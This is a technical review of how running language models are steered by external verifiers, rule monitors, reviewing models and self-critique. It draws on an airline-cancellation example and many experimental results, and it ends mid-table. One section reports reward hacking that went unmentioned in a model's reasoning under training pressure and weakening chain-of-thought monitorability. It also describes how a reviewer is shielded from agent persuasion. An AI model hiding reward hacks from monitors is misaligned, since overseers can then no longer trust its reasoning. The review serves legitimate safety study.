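# Formal verifiers and automated assessors in place of human feedback and self-critique when steering a running language model

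## How a running language model is steered by feedback

Runtime control is the steering of a language model's outputs or actions while it runs, without changing its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A language model generates text, and when developers connect it to tools, such as a booking database or a command line, it becomes an agent whose text can trigger actions outside the conversation. Some answers will be wrong and some actions harmful, so developers have each one judged before it takes effect. The judgement can come from a person, usually the user, or from the model itself, which critiques its own output in ordinary language (self-critique). It can also come from an external assessor, meaning anything other than the user or the model's own critique that judges an output or action and returns a verdict. Examples include a proof checker, a short script that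 blocks file deletions, and a second language model that reviews the first one's commands.

Developers now use external assessors for work that people or self-critique used to do. The results depend on how trustworthy the assessors' verdicts are and how much of what matters they check.

Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that an ordinary program will never break a given rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats such proofs as currently impractical for a whole system that contains a language model. Checking during the run is therefore something of a fallback, though the survey presents it as a complement to proofs rather than a substitute.

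### The control loop

The model proposes a candidate, which can be an answer, a plan or a single action. An evaluator judges the candidate, and a controller, usually ordinary code, then accepts it, sends it back for another try, blocks it or asks a person.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, built an agent loop in which only external checks, not the model's own claim to have finished, can accept a candidate. They argue for putting the controller in code because a loop run entirely from the prompt requires the model to remember the state of the work, count its own attempts and decide when it is done, all while writing the next candidate. Code keeps the count outside the model and stops the loop at a fixed budget.

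Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe the controller's choice as a decision under uncertainty. At each step it can commit to the candidate, verify further, branch to an alternative, roll back or abstain, and it should pick the action with the lowest expected loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(s, a)]

Here s is the true state of the work, which the controller cannot observe directly, and L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a in that state. With only two options, accept and reject, the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability that the candidate is wrong, given the verdict. Accepting is the better choice when

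p × (cost of accepting a wrong candidate) < (1 − p) × (cost of rejecting a right one)

If wrongly accepting is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing, the controller should accept only when p, the probability that accepting would be wrong, is below 1/11, or about 9%. Cai and colleagues present the general rule as an ideal because current models do not represent such probabilities explicitly.

Working controllers mostly follow fixed rules, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applied three rules to the same failed check. Under the mildest, the software recorded the failure and let the action go ahead. Under the second, the agent received the objection and could redraft up to twice, after which its last draft went through even if it failed. Under the strictest, the software blocked a draft that still failed, ended the episode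 and passed the customer to a human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another rule, used in the coding agent Claude Code. When the software blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, divide the work into specification (stating formally what the agent may do), verification (checking whether its plan complies) and enforcement (acting when it does not). The check can come before, during or after execution, but only a check that finishes before an action runs can prevent an irreversible one.

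### An airline agent asked to cancel a booking

A cancellation request shows how the sources of feedback differ. The setting comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and change records in a database. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, print the airline policy that its successor uses. The agent must first obtain the customer's ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these conditions holds:

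- The customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The ticket is business class.
- The customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason.

The insurance covers health and weather. The booking software checks none of this and will cancel whatever the agent tells it to cancel.

Suppose a customer bought an insured economy ticket four days ago and now wants to cancel because of a change of plans. The request meets none of the conditions for cancelling, so the agent should refuse. It drafts a cancellation anyway because it treats the insurance as sufficient.

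The user, asked to confirm, answers yes. That is good evidence about what the customer wants and no evidence at all about the airline's rules. (The policy requires an explicit yes before changes to the booking database, but its list of such changes leaves out cancellation, while the benchmark's retail policy includes it. Whoever turns the policy into a formal rule has to decide what the omission means.)

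When prompted to critique its own draft, the model might write that a change of plans is not a covered reason. It might equally write that the customer qualifies because they have insurance, since the misreading behind the draft can also affect the critique.

An external rule check looks up the booking time, cabin, flight status and insurance in the record, takes the customer's stated reason, finds all four conditions false and blocks the call. Ideally it also returns the failed insurance condition so that the agent can explain the refusal. Because the stated reason comes from the conversation, a customer who falsely claimed to be ill would pass the check. A slightly wrong rule would let the honest customer pass as well. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains a true-or-false checklist for airline cancellations whose insurance line covers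 only the cabin and whether the customer bought insurance. A monitor that enforced that line exactly as written would approve the honest customer's cancellation.

Im recorded a case in which the agent cancelled a reservation against the policy, and three automated evaluators then scored the finished episode. The first compared the final database with the correct one and failed the episode. The second, a language model, received the transcript of the conversation, which had ended politely, and passed the episode. The third, a rule that used no model, checked whether the task called for a database change and whether one had occurred, and labelled the episode a premature commitment. The first and third evaluators relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a live airline would not already have.

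### Kinds of assessor

A verifier is an assessor that checks an output against a specification, which is a formal statement of the criterion the output must meet. Proof checkers, plan validators, rule monitors and test suites are verifiers. A reviewing model, which approves or denies actions in place of a person, usually works from instructions in ordinary language. The table is ordered from most to least formal.

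| Assessor | Needs as input | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A statement in a formal language and a complete proof | Accept, or the step that fails |
| Plan validator | Formal descriptions of the actions, starting state and goal, plus a plan | Valid or invalid, sometimes with the failing step |
| Rule monitor | Rules, the proposed action and a record of earlier events | Allow, block or another preset response |
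| Test suite | A program that runs, and test cases with expected results | Pass or fail for each case |
| Reviewing model | Written instructions and selected parts of the transcript | A yes or no, a score or a critique |

A proof checker can establish that a proof meets its formal specification but, as Cai and colleagues point out, not that anyone has interpreted an underspecified question as its author intended.

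A related tool, the logical solver, searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, so it can return a counterexample. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe an Amazon Web Services product that translates written policies and chatbot answers into logic and tests the answers with a solver. In their example, a park charges $50, less in low season, with a discount for seniors and the option of prepaid credits. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but the solver finds a way of paying partly in credits that brings the total to about $35.34. The verdict is "satisfiable", meaning that the answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it. The system returns both a scenario in which $35.40 is enough and one in which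 it is not. Other possible verdicts are "valid", "invalid" and "impossible" (the premises contradict the policy), and there are separate verdicts for text that is ambiguous, untranslatable or too complex to judge.

Plan validators can also return more than a rejection. In one of the text-adventure games that Ray and Goyal used, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The basic error message reported only that the command was not admissible. A fuller message gave the failing command, its position in the plan and twelve commands the game would accept at that point, including one to take the spork from the chest.

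A monitor checks each proposed action against a specification before the action runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example of an agent with access to a bank account, a transfer triggers the rule, the check returns true if the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The other possible enforcements are to stop, to run a preset action, or to have the model examine its own plan. A formal rule can therefore still rely on human attention or self-critique.

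Some monitors are short scripts, such as one in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation that reads a proposed shell command and returns "deny" if it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories without asking for confirmation. Others track the order of events. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which checks rules about what must already have happened in a conversation. An airline could use such a rule to require the customer's approval before any change to a booking.

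Using a test suite requires less theory than using a formal verifier. Someone writes down inputs and expected results, and the suite runs the program and checks whether its results match. When a test fails, it helps to give the model the file and line, the failing assertion and the observed error.

The reviewing model in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. A fast first pass returns only block or allow. A slower second pass then re-examines whatever the first pass flagged, reasoning in writing.

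Deterministic checks such as unit tests and theorem provers give better-grounded verdicts than a reviewing model does, but *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) notes that they often suit only one task, cover only part of the problem, or take a lot of work to build and maintain. Reviewing models are appealing largely because they accept almost any input.

### False accepts, false rejects, credibility and coverage

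An assessor that returns a yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Assessor accepts | Assessor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output or harmless action** | Correct accept | False reject |
| **Wrong output or dangerous action** | False accept | Correct reject |

In the airline example, a false accept cancels the insured economy ticket, while a false reject denies a cancellation to a business-class passenger who was entitled to it. Missing input can cause either error. In Im's experiment, the checking step received a summary that left out the order status and the customer's authentication, and it rejected valid requests.

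Credibility is the probability that a verdict is right, given that the assessor issued one. It is calculated within a column of the table, so the credibility of an acceptance is the number of correct accepts divided by all accepts. Coverage is the share of relevant outputs, actions and properties that the assessor examines, and the table does not show it. Ray and Goyal gave a model 15 programming tasks with one visible test each, and all 15 first answers passed. One of them then failed the hidden full suite because of a fault that the visible test, which worked correctly, did not cover.

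The same errors can give very different error rates depending on the denominator. On one dataset, the system An and colleagues describe, at its strictest setting, produced 169 correct accepts, 10 false accepts, 548 correct rejects and 962 false rejects.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness", as the developers define it | 1 − 10/1,689 decisions | 99.4% |
| Share of wrong statements accepted | 10/558 | 1.8% |
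| Credibility of an acceptance | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Credibility of a rejection | 548/1,510 | 36.3% |

A rejection here means only that the system could not establish that the answer was valid, so the last figure reflects the downside of deliberate caution. The first figure deserves more suspicion, because an assessor that rejected everything would score 100% on it.

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) defines a logical system as sound if every statement it can derive is true, so a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsound. Similarly, a sound verifier never accepts an output that breaks its criterion. The criterion itself can still be wrong, as with the checklist that did not include asking why the insured customer was cancelling.

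"False positive" means opposite things in different papers. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), it is an invalid plan that the checker judged valid, which is a false accept. Anthropic uses the term for a harmless action that the reviewing model blocked, which is a false reject. The meanings differ because each checker counts what it looks for as the positive, which is validity in the first case and danger in the second. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses "coverage" more narrowly, for whether each relevant written requirement has at least one formal rule, and "faithfulness" for whether each rule has a basis in the text.

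Dantas and colleagues measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule, because error counts alone do not show whether it did its job. An airline agent that refused every cancellation would break no cancellation rule, but it would succeed only on tasks where refusing was correct.

Better engineering can often reduce both kinds of error, but not always to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that for some policies no computable check can be perfect, even if the check is a language model, so whoever sets the policy must choose between blocking too much and passing too much. This limit doesn't apply to a policy that only bans a fixed set of phrasings. The result also doesn't set a minimum for the average error, so an imperfect guardrail may still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

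### Why replace the person or the self-critique

An airline employee who read every proposed cancellation would probably catch the insurance mistake. But agents can propose actions faster than people can read them, and people who must approve many harmless requests in a row tend to stop paying attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Self-critique takes no human time, but the model that checks the output is the same one that produced it, with the same training and often the same misreading. Asking it again may not help if it makes the error consistently.

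An external assessor can avoid repeating the model's mistakes if it bases its verdict on something the model did not write, such as a booking record or the actual output of a program. A reviewing model does this less reliably, since two language models can misread a policy in the same way.

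## How reliable a model's critique of its own work is

Self-critique became popular in 2023, when researchers reported that language models could improve their own output by critiquing and revising it. The models in those experiments are now obsolete, so the scores below are only of historical interest. The experiments are still useful because several separated the effect of the model's own judgement from other possible causes of the improvement.

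### Verbal self-correction in 2023

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model write a draft, then give feedback on it and rewrite it with that feedback in the prompt, for up to four rounds. Their prompts included examples of feedback that pointed to a specific fault and suggested a concrete change, such as replacing a slow loop with a formula. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the final versions scored on average about 20 percentage points higher than the first drafts.

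The gains from self-critique varied a lot by task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 15% to 45%. On maths word problems, GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained 0.2 points each. ChatGPT found no errors in 94% of its maths answers. Since about a quarter of its first answers were wrong, it must have missed the errors in most of those. When an external source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

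A wrong step in a calculation is harder to spot than a missing word in a draft, because it can look just like a right one. Some of the largest gains from self-critique are weaker evidence than the maths scores. In dialogue, for example, the score is based on which reply the judges preferred, and the judges included GPT-4 itself.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let an agent attempt the same task several times. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, and the software added it to the prompt for the next attempt. The agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household chores. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, rose from 80% to 91%.

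In most of these experiments, though, something other than the model's opinion detected the failure. The best result on the chores used a handwritten rule that made the agent reflect when it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or when it took more than 30 actions. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and the computer ran them.

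The model's own tests were only as good as its understanding of the problem. On MBPP, a second set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the MBPP programs that passed all the model's tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, where the same model wrote the tests.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with both tests and reflection, 60% with tests alone, and 52% with reflection alone. Without tests, the agent could not determine whether a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. The 68% and 52% results each differ from the unaided result by only four problems, which is weak evidence by itself, but larger experiments later found the same pattern.

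### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested self-critique on problems where a simple program can settle whether an answer is right. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 100 problems of each of these types:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24.
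- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network, using a fixed number of colours, so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks into a goal arrangement. The problems use STRIPS, a formalism in which each action has preconditions and effects.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** the same planning problem with the names disguised, so that an action might be "succumb" and its precondition "pain".

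Self-critique involves deciding whether the answer is right, writing a critique if it is not, and using the critique in the next attempt. Stechly and colleagues first had GPT-4 do all of this for up to 15 rounds. They then had a sound verifier produce the verdict and the critique, and varied how much feedback GPT-4 received. Finally, they dropped the critique and resent GPT-4 the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

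| Percentage solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no check | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Self-critique, reasoning step by step | 32 | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Sound verifier, reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, reports first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, reports all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
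| Sound verifier, up to 15 bare retries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, up to 25 bare retries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Ordinary self-critique lowered the score on every problem type except Blocksworld. To find out why, Stechly and colleagues separately tested GPT-4's verdicts on a mix of right and wrong answers.

| GPT-4's errors as a checker | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
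|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers rejected, step by step | 4.3% | 60.2% | 23.9% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, step by step | 0.2% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 3.2% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. A loop with such a checker discards a correct first answer, generates another, and often ends on a worse one when the rounds run out, which is how the score could fall from 16% to 2%.

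GPT-4's low rate of false accepts in graph colouring is misleading, because only five of the 30 colourings it accepted were right on this mix of right and wrong colourings. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time.

The written critiques were also unreliable. In graph colouring, GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour and falsely claimed that they were connected. It did this for 72 of 100 correct colourings. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

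Replacing GPT-4's verdict with one from a sound verifier raised the score on every problem type, and retrying with the original prompt alone kept most of the gain. These retries also use fewer tokens, because the prompt does not grow with each failed attempt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from having enough guesses and a verifier that could recognise a correct one. The last row of the first table supports this conclusion, since choosing the most common of 15 guesses did about as well as a single guess. They recommend building systems around external verifiers, an approach they call LLM-Modulo.

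They also report that the detail of the feedback made very little difference, but their Blocksworld result doesn't fit that claim. Naming the first faulty step raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 retries without a critique achieved. A critique can apparently help when it is correct.

The step-by-step rows come from a rerun in which GPT-4 had to reason in writing before giving its verdict. With this change, its verdicts in the Game of 24 were right 98.8% of the time, and the loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. The rerun used 17 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model generates) and still fell short of the 38% reached with the sound verifier. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected most correct answers, and the loop solved no problems.

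Current reasoning models write out long reasoning without being prompted, so the first self-critique row probably understates what they can do. But the rerun gives reason to doubt that more reasoning fixes every kind of check.

### What outside tools added

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave the model a tool to use before it wrote its critique. It could search Google to check a fact, run a program to check a calculation, or send text to Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. They then repeated the experiments without the tools, so the model had to supply the evidence or scores from its own knowledge.

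| Measure and model | Before correction | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, ChatGPT (change in F1) | n/a | +7.7 | +2.33 |
| Factual questions, text-davinci-003 (change in F1) | n/a | +5.6 | −0.03 |
| Chance of toxic text, ChatGPT | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K), ChatGPT | 72.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| Maths problems with tables (TabMWP), text-davinci-003 | 64.6% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

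(F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of a reference answer. The toxicity rate is the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts.)

Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial for consistent improvement. Their evidence is good for factual questions. A model that doesn't know a fact cannot supply it by rethinking its answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, still lists this limit. The toxicity result is less convincing than it looks because Perspective both supplied the feedback and graded the outcome, so some of the gain may come from suiting the text to that grader.

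The maths results partly conflict with this. In the two cases shown, most of the gain remained when the model could not see what its program had done. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, correction lowered text-davinci-003's score from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the tool.

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a good correction. Tayal and colleagues describe cases in which the model receives a correct error report from a tool but attributes the error to the wrong part of its work. A failing test, for instance, can show that a program is wrong without showing where.

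### When a model can check its own work

The older results suggest that self-critique works best when the model can carry out the whole check reliably, which is a narrower condition than the check being easy in principle. GPT-4 failed at checking graph colourings, although a program can do this by going through the connections once. Optimism about self-critique has rested largely on the fact that many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Stechly and colleagues argue that this difference may be irrelevant if a language model mostly retrieves something similar to its training data instead of running the procedure. GPT-4's success with short sums in the Game of 24 suggests that it could run some procedures when it had room to write them out.

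Even a short check can fail if the model has misunderstood the criterion, as the airline agent did with the insurance condition.

Training can also improve self-checking. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well models judged their own maths answers before and after such training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted 92.96% of its correct answers but also a large number of wrong ones. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias in graph colouring, so a controller cannot assume that a self-critic will be too harsh or too lenient. After training, the answers Qwen2.5-7B accepted were more likely to be correct and its verdicts were more accurate overall, but it also rejected somewhat more correct answers.

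*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. They also became better at judging other models' solutions, which suggests that what they learned was not specific to their own writing. Such training can produce a better checker for use at runtime, though the training itself is not runtime control because it changes the weights.

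*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes between rethinking, where a reasoning model changes its approach, and rechecking, where it goes over a result it already has. It found that much of the models' apparent reflection was repeated and often trivial rechecking. A long passage of self-checking is therefore weak evidence that the model has examined the step most likely to be wrong.

### Using a separate critic

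A different model can also write the critique. Tayal and colleagues cite work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than the model's own feedback did. They also report that correction gets worse when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, and that several models debating an answer can agree on the same mistake.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested a separate critic on recent agents without giving it any extra training. (Their "verifier" is a reviewing model in this report's terms, since it has no formal criterion.) The critic compares two attempts at a task and scores both. An ordinary model judge writes down one score for each attempt, which produced ties in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Kwok and colleagues instead used the probabilities that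 the model assigned to every possible score:

expected score = Σ p(v) × v

Here v is a possible score and p(v) is the probability that the model would write it. Suppose the critic gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another an 80% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of 4. An ordinary judge would report 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.8, so the second attempt ranks higher.

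In one example, two agents each rewrote a slow database query. The first compared its results with those of the original query, but the second never checked on the real database that its results matched the original's. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. The critic using expected scores on a 20-point scale preferred the correct attempt in 77 trials and the wrong one in 23.

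The critic chose among several attempts by scoring them repeatedly and on separate criteria, such as whether the work met every requirement and whether the logs showed errors. The critic was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than those that produced most of the attempts.

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Critic's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
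| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, selection by the critic added 3.4 of the 9 points that perfect selection would have added. On SWE-Bench, the attempts came from three models, and always using the best model would have scored 76.8%, so the critic's practical gain was 1.4 points.

Averaging repeated evaluations from the critic gave limited gains in accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, the critic picked the successful attempt over a failed one 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging reduces random variation between evaluations but cannot remove errors the critic makes every time, which Kwok and colleagues found were concentrated in the harder cases.

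Their system also has an easier task than an assessor that must accept or reject, because it ranks the available attempts and submits the top-ranked one even if all of them are wrong. The main results include no test in which GPT-5.5, which produced the Terminal-Bench attempts, ranked its own work, so they don't show how much of the gain came from using a separate model and how much from the scoring method.

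### Written reasoning that omits what the model did

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may also leave out what the model actually did. People and automated monitors read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a self-critic may rely on it when judging an answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe reading it as an effective way to detect misbehaviour in today's reasoning models, but warn that changes in training, data or scale could make it less effective.

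Google observed one such change in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put training pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run tracked reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

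Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small, so the percentages are not estimates for Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. They do show that training can remove evidence of a behaviour from a model's reasoning while the behaviour continues.

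Training pressure can make a model's reasoning harder to follow even when it doesn't target misbehaviour. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to track coin flips under a penalty for long reasoning. The penalty led the model to use abbreviations that no longer made clear what it was tracking. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the reward for short text and the need to write the reasoning out.

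Newer models may also need their written reasoning less. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a 2026 commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor could, and has more control over what the reasoning contains. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has even stronger control over its reasoning than current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

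An assessor can judge the program, answer or proposed action without relying on the model's reasoning, as the reviewing model in Claude Code does when it works without the agent's prose. But it then misses cases where the reasoning openly describes a shortcut that can't be seen in the finished work.

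## Generating answers and checking them with a sound verifier

A sound verifier checks only the finished answer, not the reasoning behind it. A system built around one can take guesses from the model and return one only if it passes. This is useful only if someone can state formally what makes an answer correct and the model produces a correct answer at least occasionally.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

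Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out the LLM-Modulo design, mainly for planning problems. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, applied it to requests such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The loop works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and proposes a complete plan.
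2. Software, sometimes with a language model's help, converts the plan into the format each critic needs.
3. A bank of critics examines it. Hard critics check whatever makes a plan right or wrong, such as the budget. Soft critics judge style or how well the plan suits the user's preferences.
4. A controller gathers the objections into a new prompt. For Myrtle Beach, the first plan broke the lodging's minimum-stay rule and listed an invalid breakfast on day three, and the new prompt pointed out both.
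5. The model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or when the retry budget runs out, in which case the user gets no plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model act as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because it might accept a bad plan. Any guarantee about an accepted plan comes entirely from the hard critics and covers only what they check.

The hard critics need a model of the domain, which for planning means each action's preconditions and effects. In LLM-Modulo, human experts write this model once per domain, using drafts suggested by a language model, and the user fills in missing details once per problem. People stay out of the retry loop because repeated prompting would take too much of their time, and because a person who knows the answer can steer the language model towards it without noticing.

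A conventional planning program could also search for the plan in place of the language model. *SokoBench* (2026) did this for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Humans wrote and verified the formal rules, the model described the individual puzzle, and a planner solved it. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer critics to planners because critics are easier to combine and a planner can only handle requests that fit its formal language.

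### What repeated tries can achieve

Let p be the probability that one try is correct. Suppose the tries are independent, and the verifier is sound and also accepts every correct answer. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The loop therefore succeeds with probability

P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 20% of the time would succeed within ten tries with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

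Real loops usually do worse than the formula predicts. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 coloured 16% of graphs correctly on the first attempt. At that rate, the formula predicts 93% within 15 attempts, but GPT-4 reached 40%.

Part of the gap arises because p differs between problems. Suppose the 20% average comes from p being 40% for half the problems and zero for the other half. Ten tries would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall. The formula can hold for each problem and still give too high a figure when applied to the average p.

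Tries can also repeat the same error. If the software always picks the model's most likely next token, resending the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, so ten tries are no more useful than one. Random sampling varies the answers, but Cai and colleagues point out that they may still share a systematic error. For example, the airline agent that misread the insurance condition could keep drafting the same cancellation.

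When p is close to zero, even independent tries help little. At p = 0.1%, it takes about 693 tries to have an even chance of success. Kambhampati and colleagues report that feedback from a plan validator raised performance on Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% on the version with disguised names. They attribute the lower figure to the model's difficulty producing plausible plans for the disguised problems. The validator ensured that any plan the system returned was correct, but the model rarely produced a correct one.

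### Results on scheduling and reasoning tasks

Gundawar and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling problem with a limit of ten rounds. The models are now obsolete.

| Percentage solved, single answer → LLM-Modulo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (flights, lodging, meals, budget) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip planning (order and length of city stays) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
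| Meeting planning (seeing friends across a city) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every score rose, but the loop still failed to produce an acceptable plan for about three quarters of the travel requests. On the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from no correct plans to six, and GPT-4o-mini still produced none.

The critics were the benchmarks' own grading code. The loop had up to ten attempts, with the grader's verdict after each, while the baseline had one attempt and no verdict. The table shows the effect of the whole loop, but not how much of it came from the critics' explanations and how much from the extra attempts. The critics also had gaps. In meeting planning, the aim was to see as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only whether the planned meetings were feasible.

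A newer system, *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), checks a model's reasoning before the answer is finished. It periodically runs a copy of the model that extracts checkable facts from the reasoning so far, such as the moves made in a maze. Verifiers check these facts while the original model keeps writing. If they find a violation, the software deletes everything written since the copy was made and inserts a description of the violation. After five corrections, it stops and returns "No solution".

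Bhat and colleagues compared this with checking only final answers, using the same verifiers and a budget of four attempts.

| Percentage correct | Check final answer only | Check during reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 88.8 | 97.9 |
| Questions about maps | 74.8 | 85.3 |
| Programming (VERINA) | 64.0 | 76.5 |

An early check can stop the model from building on a wrong step. It also adds a possible source of error, because a sound verifier can still receive wrong facts from the model that extracts them. On the mazes, only 0.04% of the extracted states were wrong.

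The loop can help less when the model is better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a pipeline that uses PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. On four sets of problems from the planning benchmark PlanBench, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline. But GPT-5.4 did much better with the pipeline than alone, reaching 100% on three of the four sets.

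### Whether the content of the feedback matters

Stechly and colleagues found that resending the original question without any critique kept most of the gain from a sound verifier. An experiment Ray and Goyal published in July 2026 seems to show the opposite.

The VeriHarness system ran the model's plans in 50 small, generated text-adventure games, each of which took two correct steps to win. If a command failed, the system asked for a new plan, up to a total of four. Every retry prompt included the rejected plan, and only the feedback differed.

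| Games won, out of 50 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position of the error and the failing command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
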